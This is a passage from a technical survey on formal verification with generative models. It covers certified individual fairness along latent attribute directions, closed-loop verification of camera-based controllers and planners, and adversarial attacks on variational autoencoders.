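When a proof fails, the verifier returns a latent code $z^*$ that the remaining layers misclassify. Someone has to decode $z^*$ to see what went wrong, which reintroduces the reconstruction gap. The decoded image may have different features from the ones that caused the error, so the complete classifier may label it correctly.

Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded the counterexamples from their segment queries and ran the classifier on the resulting images. The classifier still made the error on 34% of them for CelebA, 70% for FashionMNIST and 85% for traffic signs. The CelebA figure may rest on few cases, since each invertible head for the small gender classifier produced at most 12 counterexamples.

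They then searched for a genuine failure near each spurious one by following gradients from $z^*$. This raised the share of valid counterexamples to 100% on CelebA, 96% on FashionMNIST and 92% on traffic signs. On CelebA, the search took a median of about 3 steps, compared with 174 for a search that didn't start from the verifier's result. The verifier is therefore good at finding regions where the classifier fails on images, even though the exact code it returns often doesn't decode to a failure. If the search leaves the latent set, the new image is still a real classifier error, but it doesn't disprove the original property.

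Spurious counterexamples make the "unsafe" results harder to interpret. A failed query may mean that the classifier mislabels some real face between the two poses, or only that it would mislabel a combination of features that no face produces. Spurious counterexamples don't affect the soundness of the successful proofs, because those proofs never use the decoder.

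## How do latent attribute directions support certified individual fairness?

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. For a classifier $M$ and a rule that decides who counts as similar, the property to certify for a person $x$ is

$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ similar to } x.$$

Individual fairness is a robustness property over a set of similar people. Group fairness compares statistics between groups, so a model can satisfy it and still treat some individuals unfairly.

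*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) introduced individual fairness in a graded form, in which the outcome probabilities for two people $x$ and $y$ may differ by at most $d(x, y)$, a measure of how different the two people are. A classifier that gives everyone the same outcome always satisfies this condition, so a high rate of certified fairness means little unless the classifier is also accurate.

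The definition leaves open who counts as similar, and pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. Suppose lightening the skin tone in a 64-by-64 colour photograph changes half of its 12,288 numbers by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. This moves the photograph a Euclidean distance of about 15.7. Closing a smiling mouth might change 600 numbers by 0.5, a distance of only 12.2. Any pixel ball around the original photograph that is wide enough to contain the lighter skin tone therefore also contains the closed mouth, and a smile detector that gives one answer on the whole ball can't distinguish the closed mouth from the smile.

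### Similarity rules for tabular data

In tabular data, each sensitive attribute has its own column, so a regulator can write the similarity rule directly. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) give an example rule that treats two people as similar if all their categorical attributes except race are equal and their numerical attributes differ by at most $\alpha$.

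LCIFR divides the work between a data producer and a data consumer. The producer trains an encoder that gives similar people similar representations. For each person, the producer solves a mixed-integer programme to find the smallest box, centred on that person's representation, that contains the representations of everyone similar to them. The consumer trains a classifier on the representations and proves that it gives the same output everywhere in the box. The consumer doesn't need to know the similarity rule, and the certificate is deterministic.

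On a health dataset, with a rule that allowed both categorical and numerical changes, LCIFR raised the share of certified people from 24.7% to 97.3%, while accuracy stayed at 80.7%. On law school data, with the same kind of rule, the share rose from 11.6% to only 28.9%. The encoders in these experiments had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Exact solvers can't handle the much larger networks needed for photographs, and photographs don't have a separate input feature for skin tone.

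### A segment of similar faces

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, replace the written rule with a latent direction. Their method, LASSI, encodes a photograph with the normalising flow Glow and defines the similar people as those on the segment

$$S(x) = \{E(x) + ta : |t| \le \epsilon\},$$

where $a$ is the direction for a sensitive attribute such as pale skin. The main experiments use the difference between the average codes with and without the attribute, like the moustache direction of Mirman and colleagues. *Glow* (2018) had already used such vectors to edit faces. For the decision being certified, everyone on the segment counts as the same person. The regulator chooses the flow, the direction and $\epsilon$.

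Because Glow is invertible, the segment includes the photograph itself. Invertibility also simplifies the proof. The deployed model first encodes each image with Glow, and encoding a generated face recovers its latent code exactly. The certificate therefore only has to cover the layers after the encoder, and the verifier doesn't need to propagate bounds through Glow.

These later layers consist of a representation network, which turns the code into 512 numbers, and a classifier. In training, LASSI samples ten points on each segment and penalises the largest distance between their representations and that of the original photograph. This brings the representations closer together but doesn't guarantee anything about the points LASSI didn't sample. The guarantee comes from two kinds of smoothing.

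### Randomised smoothing for the classifier

LASSI applies randomised smoothing to the classifier, which then returns its most common label under Gaussian noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this technique. Suppose there are two labels, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, and the top label has probability 0.9. The worst case is a flat decision boundary, because no other boundary makes this probability fall faster as the input moves. A top-label probability of 0.9 puts the flat boundary 1.28 from the input. Moving the input a distance $s$ straight towards it lowers the probability to $\Phi(1.28 - s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This reaches one half at $s = 1.28$, so the smoothed label is constant within a radius of $R = 1.28$.

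The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for large networks. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against pixel changes with a Euclidean length below 0.5. The certified radius depends on the number of samples. LASSI uses 100,000 per photograph, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$ at its confidence level, even if every sample gets the same label.

### Centre smoothing for the representation

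Representations are lists of numbers, so there is no most common noisy output to return. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

Suppose a ball of radius $r$ around the centre for $x$ contains more than half of the noisy outputs for every input $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs for $x'$ then has a radius of at most $r$. These two balls must overlap because their shares of the outputs for $x'$ add up to more than the whole, so their centres are at most $2r$ apart.

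Finding $r$ requires only samples around $x$. Moving the input by $\epsilon$ can reduce the share of outputs in a ball from $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ to one half, so the ball must contain slightly more than $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ of the outputs before the move. LASSI mostly uses $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.65$, so the ball must contain 94% of the outputs before corrections for sampling error. It adds noise only to $t$, so all the samples lie along the attribute direction, although about 12% fall beyond the ends of the segment.

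Finding the exact smallest ball can be very hard. Kumar and Goldstein approximate its centre with the sampled output that has the smallest median distance to the others, which increases the bound from $2r$ to $3r$.

### Combining the two radii

Let $d$ be the farthest that the smoothed representation can move along the segment, and let $R$ be the radius within which the smoothed classifier is constant. If $d < R$, the classifier gives every point on the segment the same decision. With $r = 0.55$ and $R = 1.28$, the exact centres give $d = 1.1$, so the decision is certified. The practical approximation gives $d = 1.65$ for the same samples, so the certificate fails.

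Either smoothing step can fail because of an unlucky sample. LASSI allows a failure probability of 0.01 for the representation and 0.001 for the classifier. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of these, even if the failures are not independent, so each certificate holds with at least 98.9% confidence.

The smoothed model requires sampling for each decision. Evaluating one photograph took up to six seconds, so Peychev and colleagues tested only 312 photographs from CelebA.

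### What LASSI certified

The main task was to detect smiles. Peychev and colleagues compared LASSI with ordinary training and with training on extra images generated from the segments. The table gives percentages of test photographs, averaged over five training runs. "Ends agree" means the model gives the same answer for the original photograph and for both ends of its segment.

| Sensitive attributes | Certified: ordinary | Certified: extra images | Certified: LASSI | Ends agree: ordinary | Ends agree: LASSI |
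|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6 | 12.2 | 98.0 | 78.4 | 99.6 |
| Young | 38.2 | 43.0 | 98.8 | 95.3 | 99.6 |
| Blond hair | 3.4 | 9.4 | 94.7 | 83.3 | 99.2 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4 | 13.7 | 91.3 | 75.8 | 97.9 |
| Pale, young and blond | 0.0 | 3.6 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 96.9 |

Accuracy was between 85.3% and 86.6% for all three methods, so LASSI's certificates reduced accuracy very little compared with these baselines. A standard ResNet-18 classifier working on pixels reached 90.9%, so most of the accuracy loss comes from working with Glow's codes.

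The certified rates exaggerate how unfair the ordinary model was. For pale skin, it could be certified on fewer than 1% of photographs, but its answers agreed at both ends of the segment on 78.4%. Some of its answers may have changed in between, so 78.4% is an upper limit on how often it was fair. On the validation photographs, centre smoothing bounded the movement of its representation at about 33 on average. Two unrelated lists of 512 numbers with variance 1 are typically about 32 apart, so the bound allowed a change of skin tone to move the representation as far as a change of person. The bound may be loose, or the representation may move a long way in directions that don't affect the classifier. LASSI's training reduced this movement, which made the model much easier to certify and somewhat fairer.

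For detecting earrings, LASSI had certified rates of 96% to 99% and accuracies of 82% to 85%, slightly better than ordinary training. But 78.2% of the test photographs belong to one class, so a classifier that always predicts that class is 78.2% accurate and certifiably fair to everyone. LASSI's accuracy is about 4 to 7 percentage points higher than that.

Fairness was harder to certify for larger images. At 128 by 128 pixels, the certified rate for pale skin in smile detection fell to 70.6% and varied considerably between training runs.

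LASSI can also train the representation before a task is chosen. Peychev and colleagues replaced the classification loss with one that preserves enough information to reconstruct Glow's latent code, then trained classifiers for seven tasks, including detecting open mouths and wavy hair. Certified fairness rates were 87.5% to 96.0% for single sensitive attributes, and 80.4% to 87.0% when pale skin, youth and blond hair were all treated as sensitive.

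LASSI was also tested on less skewed data from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. The direction came from the label "Black", and the task was to predict age. With two age groups, LASSI raised the certified rate from 5.7% to 95.0% and accuracy from 69.0% to 72.0%. With all nine age groups, its certified rate was 65.9%, compared with 0% for the ordinary model.

### Is sampling necessary here?

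The classifiers in these experiments are linear, so the distance from a point to the decision boundary has an exact formula. A data consumer could use this distance as $R$ and avoid the second source of sampling error. Randomised smoothing becomes useful when the consumer chooses a deeper classifier.

The first source is also avoidable. All the segments for one attribute are parallel, so a model could remove the component of each code along $a$ before computing the representation. Every face on a segment would then have the same representation, which would give a deterministic certificate for every photograph and every value of $\epsilon$, apart from rounding error. Removing one to three of the 12,288 dimensions might reduce accuracy only slightly, but Peychev and colleagues don't test this. Centre smoothing would still be needed if the direction depended on the photograph or the path were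 curved. The proof is easy for a fixed direction, and most of the difficulty is in choosing a direction that represents the attribute.

### What a direction carries with it

Latent attribute directions often mix attributes. A direction computed as the difference between the average latent codes of two groups of photographs includes everything that differs between the groups. If the faces labelled pale also smile more, moving towards pale adds some smile. A smile detector certified along this direction must then ignore part of what it should detect.

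LASSI's results depend strongly on how the attribute direction is chosen. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) used generated faces to test a smile classifier, without certifying it, and found several facial characteristics that affected its answers. LASSI can use that paper's method for finding a direction, which trains a linear classifier to recognise the attribute in the latent codes and moves perpendicular to its boundary. With this direction for youth, the ordinary model's certified rate rose from 38.2% to 73.1%, although the segment was longer. For pale skin, it rose from 0.6% to 34.0%, with a slightly shorter segment. Another kind of direction, designed to account for correlations with the task, gave the ordinary model 89.0% for pale skin, and LASSI's lead over the better baseline was then at most 9.7 points.

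Peychev and colleagues reply that LASSI works with any attribute direction and will benefit from better ones. The proof does hold for any direction, but two certificates for "skin tone" can cover different changes to the face, so the certified rate means little unless the regulator has examined the direction.

Annotators also disagree about skin tone labels. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to judge the skin tone visible in an image, while some dermatologists tried to infer the tone of skin not exposed to the sun. *Skin Deep* (2023) suggests that annotators may agree less about patches of skin than about portraits, because patches give them less context.

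Random labelling mistakes shorten the difference between the two averages without changing its direction, so the same $\epsilon$ covers a smaller change. Systematic mistakes, such as a tendency to label brightly lit faces as pale, can change the direction so that the segment varies the lighting as well as the skin. Only 4.3% of the photographs in CelebA's training set have the "pale skin" label, so the direction depends on a small share of the data.

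Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that human perception and social constructs can affect whether a similarity set is valid, and that Glow may reproduce biases in its training data. They avoided gender and judgemental labels such as "attractive", and recommend that people inspect the generated faces, but a regulator who rejects the labels they used still has no reason to accept the certificate.

### Do the certificates hold for real variations?

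The 98.9% confidence accounts for sampling errors within the segment, but not for the chance that Glow represents a change of skin tone badly. Peychev and colleagues say that certificates may not always transfer to the real world.

They checked the sampling guarantee by looking for certified photographs for which the model gave different answers at the two ends of the segment. Across 150 trained models, each tested on 312 photographs, they found eight cases, far fewer than the guarantee allows.

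Testing the similarity set itself requires real images of the same person with different attributes, which CelebA doesn't have. Peychev and colleagues instead used 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated scenes that shows each object at 15 orientations. They trained classifiers to recognise an object's colour from data in which colour and orientation were correlated. Ordinary training reached 32.0% accuracy and produced no certificates. LASSI reached 100% accuracy and certified 81.3% of 300 test objects.

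LASSI gave different answers at different orientations for only one of the 300 objects, and it did not certify that object at any orientation. This is the desired result, but a single unfair case is a weak test of the certificates. Simple shapes are also much easier to model than faces.

### Smoothing over image changes that don't add up

LASSI's proof relies on a convenient property of segments, which is that moving by $t$ and then by $t'$ has the same effect as moving by $t + t'$. Many image changes lack this property. If we zoom-blur an image twice, for example, the result is generally not a single zoom blur of some other strength. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, extend randomised smoothing to these changes by training a surrogate network,

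$$\tau(\theta, x) = H(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x)),$$

to imitate the change, where $\theta$ is its strength. The surrogate encodes the strength and the image separately, adds the encodings, and decodes the sum.

GSmooth adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the strength and further noise of standard deviation $\sigma_2$ to the summed encoding. The second noise compensates for the part of the change that doesn't add up. If $F_1$ is linear and $\beta$ is the largest size of this mismatch, measured with derivatives of the two encoders, the certified radius is

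$$R = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2M}, \qquad M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\beta^2}{\sigma_2^2}}.$$

With $\beta = 0$, this is the ordinary formula. For $\sigma_1 = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. A mismatch of $\beta = 0.2$ with $\sigma_2 = 0.1$ reduces it to 0.45.

On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified a 110-layer classifier's accuracy at 39.7% against rotational blur, 44.6% against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation. None of the earlier methods in their comparison could certify these changes. For rotational blur, an attack designed for the smoothed model reduced accuracy to 45.0%, so the certified accuracy wasn't far below the model's true robust accuracy.

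GSmooth also corrects for errors in the surrogate. Hao and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's images always lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the radius for the real change is at least $R(1 - A\varepsilon)$, where $A$ depends on the surrogate but not the classifier. LASSI has no such correction. Researchers can compare the surrogate with the real blur because a program can blur any image, although errors on test images only estimate the worst case. They cannot make the same comparison for skin tone, because no program can produce the true photograph of a person with a different skin tone.

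### Newer methods for named features

Several newer methods certify individual fairness for inputs that list the sensitive features explicitly. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) uses convex relaxations, which need much less computation than LCIFR's exact solver, and bounds fairness over distributions of people. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) applies randomised smoothing with a regulator's table of weights for differences between attributes. *FairProof* (2024) fixes the sensitive features at each possible value in turn, computes how far the other features can change, and reports the smallest radius.

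All of these except the distributional bounds are local, so they apply only to one person and people similar to that person. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for global individual fairness, where changing a sensitive feature never changes the answer for any input. Such fairness is hard to verify after training. In an earlier study they cite, a verifier found 19 of 25 classifiers unfair and could not decide the other 6.

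Zhang and Sun therefore start with a network that is provably fair, such as one with a constant output, and train it with updates designed to preserve fairness. The updates use randomised response, a technique that protects sensitive attributes by randomising their recorded values. They prove that the network remains fair after training, so it needs no separate verification, and report that their method is much more efficient than certified training.

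Their definition requires the sensitive feature to be a separate input, which a photograph doesn't provide. With a flow, the position along $a$ could serve as the sensitive feature, and the rest of the latent code could represent the person. This would give a global guarantee for every image the flow can encode, but the guarantee would still depend on whether $a$ represents skin tone.

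## How are generators used to verify controllers and planners?

A certificate for a classifier covers one decision at a time, but when a network steers a vehicle from camera images, each decision affects the next image. The vehicle's state, such as its position and heading, determines the camera image. The network turns that image into an action, and the action changes the state. A small steering error that is harmless once can push an aircraft off a runway if it recurs for ten seconds, so verification has to cover the whole loop of state, image and action.

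The camera is the only part of the control loop without a usable formula. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that no established mathematical model exists for the images a system might encounter. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a conditional GAN, whose generator takes the vehicle's state and a latent code. Joining this generator to the controller gives a network that takes only these few numbers and returns an action. Existing methods for controllers with low-dimensional inputs can then analyse the loop.

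### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Katz and colleagues studied an aircraft taxiing at $v = 5$ metres per second. Its state consists of its distance $p$ from the centreline and its heading error $\theta$. A network estimates both from an image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$ using these estimates. In a time step $\Delta t$, the state changes by

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi,$$

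where $L$ is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels.

Katz and colleagues took 10,000 frames from a flight simulator, covering a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They trained a convolutional GAN on these frames, then trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it, because most verifiers couldn't handle the GAN. Two latent coordinates represent what the state leaves out, mainly the aircraft's distance along the runway, which affects whether a dash of the centreline is visible.

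The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into 128 by 128 cells, 16,384 in total.
2. For each cell, use zonotopes and input splitting to find the lowest and highest steering angles over all its states and all latent codes.
3. Put these extremes into the equations of motion to get a rectangle that contains every possible next state, and list all the cells it touches.
4. Mark the cells off the runway as unsafe. Then mark every cell that can lead to a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

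An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway. The unmarked cells cover every position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. Most of the exceptions are near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also tracked which cells the aircraft could reach from a start within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading. After 16 seconds, the reachable cells had shrunk to a small region near the centreline, where the aircraft then stays.

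The latent code can change arbitrarily between steps, so the proof covers centreline dashes that appear and disappear in an impossible order. Including these sequences makes the property harder to prove but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The range of latent codes limits the guarantee. The generator was trained on codes between −1 and 1, but it often produced artefacts near the edges of this range. Katz and colleagues noticed this in their initial verification results and cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the codes. This is reasonable only if the remaining codes can produce the images the camera would capture.

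To test this, they used a verifier to find, for each training frame, the closest image the generator can produce for the same state. They defined recall as the share of frames within a chosen distance of their closest generated image. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from black to white, although the error is usually spread over the whole image. Narrowing the latent range made little difference to recall. Another generator, which had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes, scored poorly. But they computed recall on the same simulator frames they used for training, so it doesn't measure how well the generator reproduces new views or images from a real camera.

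### How errors build up around the loop

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identified two sources of over-approximation in this method. One is that the method bounds the action separately from the state. Suppose the state $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the controller outputs $u = x$, and the next state is $x - 0.5u$. The true next state lies between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that uses only the bounds 0 and 1 on $u$, and not the fact that $u = x$, gets a range from −0.5 to 1, three times as wide.

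The other source is rounding to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues' main example is a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle, with cells 0.6 metres long and a controller that acts 20 times a second. If the car creeps forward at 0.2 metres per second, it moves 1 centimetre per step. A cell that moves 1 centimetre overlaps the next cell, so the analysis treats that whole cell as reachable, and the same happens again at the following step. After 5 seconds the reachable set has crossed the 60 metres to the stationary vehicle, although the car has moved at most 1 metre.

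Composition reduces the first error by including the equations of motion in the network that the verifier analyses, so that the verifier keeps the relation between state and action. For the aircraft, adding these equations as a layer failed because the verifier's early bounds on the steering angle were so loose that the tangent became infinite. Cai and colleagues instead analysed the ReLU network exactly and enclosed the equations of motion in linear bounds.

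Unrolling reduces the second error by copying the generator, controller and equations of motion several times into one long network. The verifier then rounds to cells only once every few steps. Each copy needs its own latent code, so both the network and its input grow.

On the runway, the reachable region eventually settled at 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition, and 240 with both composition and two-step unrolling. The original region is 175% larger than the 240-cell one. But analysing two steps together took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 hours for a single step.

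### A braking system with 10,000 cells

The braking system uses 32-by-32-pixel images and four latent coordinates. The car must stop before it reaches the obstacle, from distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second. In simulations with the generated images, the car crashed from starting points in 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Of the remaining cells, composition alone proved none safe, two-step unrolling proved 384 safe, and three-step unrolling proved 2,669 safe.

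Running the controller less often made the proofs easier, because the car moves farther between steps and rounding matters less. At 5 actions a second, 3.5% of cells remained undecided, compared with 38.7% at 20. However, 4.4% more cells were unsafe, so the change also made the system slightly more dangerous.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided all the remaining cells at the original rate. They follow bounds forward from each starting cell. If these become too loose, a backward analysis checks whether any state within the bounds can still reach the obstacle. This combination provided 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs, while unrolling provided only 3, for reasons they have not yet worked out. They also applied their procedure to colour images from a new camera model:

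| Images and verifier | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete result for grey images took 1,043 GPU-hours. Nearly all the undecided cells for colour images were ones the procedure had not yet analysed.

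These counts are weaker evidence about the camera than they seem, because the images can affect the outcome in only about 30% of the state space. With Akinwande and colleagues' constants, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the controller doesn't brake, and at 7.93 m/s² at full braking. A car at speed $v$ with constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. It therefore crashes from about 32% of the state space whatever the camera shows, and stops safely from about 39% whatever the camera shows. Cai and colleagues' 2,669 proofs are fewer than the number of cells from which the car would stop without any braking command.

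The grey images also vary very little. Cai and colleagues list a standard Gaussian as the distribution of the latent codes, but their proofs cover only values within 0.01 of zero in each coordinate. A code drawn from that Gaussian falls in this box about 4 times in a billion, so the analysis in effect tests roughly one image per distance. The complete result by Akinwande and colleagues uses the same box.

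### Does a camera model need a latent code?

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that latent codes are harmful in verification. The codes have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range to verify, and a cautious range includes images the camera would never produce. Their generator takes only the state as input and produces one image for each state. Part of its training loss penalises images that make the controller act differently than it would on the real frame. On a braking system and three simple control tasks, the resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a conditional GAN.

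Some of this improvement must come from covering fewer images. If the same road looks different at noon and at dusk, a generator with one image per state can represent at most one of the two appearances, and a proof for noon doesn't cover dusk. Geng and colleagues are right that the range of an uninterpreted code is arbitrary, but in the braking benchmark it was far too narrow rather than too wide.

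Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent code and give it a physical meaning. For the colour images, the code represents the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. A user can then tell which conditions the certificate covers. The code rescales and shifts whole channels of the image, which suits changes in brightness but probably suits moving shadows less well.

This model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN that Cai and colleagues used for colour images. It also matched held-out frames better, scoring 0.823 on a structural similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, while the GAN scored 0.489. The new model had an advantage in this comparison. Its training frames came from the same set of simulated drives as the test frames, while the GAN had trained on other, unpublished data. The new model also received the correct height of the sun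 for each test frame. Both models imitate a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

### The conditional-GAN benchmark

Cai and colleagues' braking generators take five numbers, a distance and four latent coordinates, and the conditional GANs in VNN-COMP also take five. But the competition's properties concern a single pass through a generator and its discriminator, with no controller. Solving them shows that a verifier can bound such a generator, which is much easier than following a car for 238 steps.

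Brix and colleagues list α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum among the tools that entered this benchmark in 2024, while CORA and NeVer2 did not enter it. As with the shear benchmark, the relative scores don't show how many properties the best tool solved.

Larger generators can be verified in a closed loop, but this takes a lot of computing time and memory. With the colour GAN and a controller that acts 10 times a second, Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 of the braking system's 10,000 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided. Their three-step analysis took about 3,600 hours of computing. When Akinwande and colleagues tried the same GAN at 20 actions a second, the problem didn't fit in the memory of an H100, a high-end data-centre graphics card.

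### Certifying a generator that makes plans

A generator can also produce the plan that a vehicle will follow. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) trained GANs and diffusion models to turn a starting position and a latent code into a path, which is a sequence of positions. They specified the path's requirements as a formula in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always stay clear of the walls and eventually reach the goal". The formula also gives each path a numerical margin that is positive if the path meets the requirements.

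Certified guidance finds regions of latent space that produce only acceptable paths:

1. Draw a random latent code and use gradient ascent to increase the margin of its path.
2. Place a box around the improved code, extending 0.01 in each direction, and use linear bounds to prove that every code in the box gives an acceptable path.
3. Widen the box by 0.005 in each direction and repeat the proof, until it fails or the box meets another one.
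4. Start again from a new random code, up to 20 times for a GAN and 5 for a diffusion model.

If $B$ is the union of the certified boxes and $p$ is the original latent distribution, the planner then draws its codes from

$$p_\phi(z) = \frac{p(z)}{p(B)} \quad \text{for } z \in B,$$

and never from outside $B$. The generator needs no retraining, and codes inside the boxes keep their relative probabilities.

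The table shows what percentage of sampled paths met the specification. Ordinary guidance uses gradient ascent without a proof.

| Generator and task | Unmodified | Ordinary guidance | Certified guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, U-shaped maze | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| GAN, road junction | 27 | 72 | 100 |
| GAN, obstacles | 11 | 96 | 100 |
| GAN, drone in a city | 47 | 99 | 100 |
| Diffusion, U-shaped maze | 26 | 87 | 100 |
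| Diffusion, road junction | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Diffusion, obstacles | 9 | 56 | 100 |

In the obstacle task, every training path met the specification, but about nine in ten paths from the unmodified generators violated it, so learning from safe examples was not enough to make the planner safe.

Drawing paths from the unmodified GANs and discarding the bad ones is much simpler and can give the same guarantee, because a finished path is easy to check against a known map. This method took about 3 seconds to produce 200 good paths, or 15 milliseconds each, compared with about half a second for certified guidance and 20 minutes for ordinary guidance. The main advantage of certified guidance is that the first path is always acceptable, which matters if the vehicle has no time to try again.

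This advantage reduces the variety of the plans. The maze GAN has about 24 latent coordinates. Even a box extending 0.5 in each direction from the origin would contain only about one in ten billion of its codes, while 8% of all codes give acceptable paths. The planner therefore samples variations on at most 20 plans and leaves out nearly all the other acceptable paths.

Each certificate also applies to only one starting position and is slow to produce. One proof attempt took about 2 minutes for a GAN and 2 hours for a diffusion model. Widening one box from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 19 successful proofs, or about 38 minutes for a GAN and 38 hours for a diffusion model. Giacomarra and colleagues kept the diffusion models small, with six denoising steps and shorter paths, and still couldn't certify one for the drone task. At this speed, it would be hard to use a diffusion model as the camera in a control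 loop, where the verifier has to bound a new image at every step, and none of the camera studies above used one.

The generator's realism matters much less for a planner than for a camera model. A proof about generated images may not apply to the real images they stand in for. A planner's generator produces the actual plan, so a proof that the positions listed in a path avoid the walls on the map holds however little the path resembles the training data. The map can still be wrong, and the vehicle may be unable to follow the path. Training on realistic paths makes impossible turns less likely, but the specifications in these experiments don't rule them out. The specifications also cover only the listed positions, so a vehicle moving straight from one to the next could still hit a corner unless the required distance from the walls is large enough.

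## How easily are variational autoencoders attacked, and what can be certified about them?

A planner can sample its own latent codes, but a certificate for a photograph usually covers a region around the code $E(x)$ that an encoder computes. If someone changes the pixels slightly and the code moves a long way, the certified region moves with it. The verifier may then correctly prove that a classifier recognises a person in every pose, but that person is not the one in the photograph.

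Limiting the encoder's sensitivity would contain this problem. Suppose the code never moves by more than $b$ times the Euclidean length of the pixel change. A latent ball of radius $\rho$ around $E(x)$ then contains the code of every image within $\rho/b$ of $x$. If the classifier takes the code as input, as in AuditAI, a certificate for the ball also certifies all of those images. If the classifier takes pixels as input, the certificate covers only the images' reconstructions. With $b = 5$, a latent ball of radius 0.01, the largest that Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify, corresponds to pixel changes of length up to 0.002, about half a brightness level in a single pixel.

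### Early attacks on autoencoders

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, looked for a small distortion $d$ that makes an autoencoder reconstruct a different image, chosen in advance. They kept the network fixed and minimised

$$\Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\|d\|,$$

where $z_a$ and $z_t$ are the codes of the distorted image and the target, and $C$ sets the penalty for distortion. For VAEs, they measured the difference $\Delta$ between the two code distributions with the KL divergence.

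The attacks used 25 pairs of images from MNIST and 25 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 100 values of $C$ for each pair. Distortions of the size that misleads a classifier barely changed the reconstructions, and getting very close to the target required heavy distortion. Between these extremes, the attacker's gains were roughly proportional to the added distortion. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and the MNIST models were much more resistant than the SVHN models.

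When Tabacof and colleagues attacked classifiers, the scores before the softmax also changed in proportion to the distortion, but the softmax turned this steady change into a sudden one. With two classes, for example, moving the wrong class's score from 3 below the right class's to 3 above it raises the wrong class's probability from about 5% to 95%. Autoencoders therefore seem safer partly because they have no threshold to cross, but adding a classifier that takes the latent code as input reintroduces one.

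The attacks in *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) were more successful. One also matches the target's latent code. Another adapts the VAE's training loss to make the reconstruction match the target's reconstruction. A third attacks a classifier attached to the latent code, but this often gave poor reconstructions because the classifier could be confident about codes unlike any in its training data. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attacks fooled VAEs and VAE-GAN hybrids on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA.

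Tabacof and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the output only blurred the reconstruction, while Kos and colleagues found them very effective. The experimental settings, the measure of success, or both may explain the difference. Tabacof and colleagues measured the pixel distance to one target image. Kos and colleagues proposed using a classifier to judge attacks automatically, and a classifier can label a reconstruction as a 0 well before it matches a particular image of a 0.

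Kos and colleagues imagined a sender who uses a VAE to compress pictures. The attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its code into a request for money. Le and colleagues' communication system also sends codes, but the attacker disturbs the transmitted code instead. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) also studies attacks on the code, which aim to spoil the decoded images. A robust encoder does not help against attacks on the code, because they happen after encoding.

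### Why a VAE has a margin of robustness

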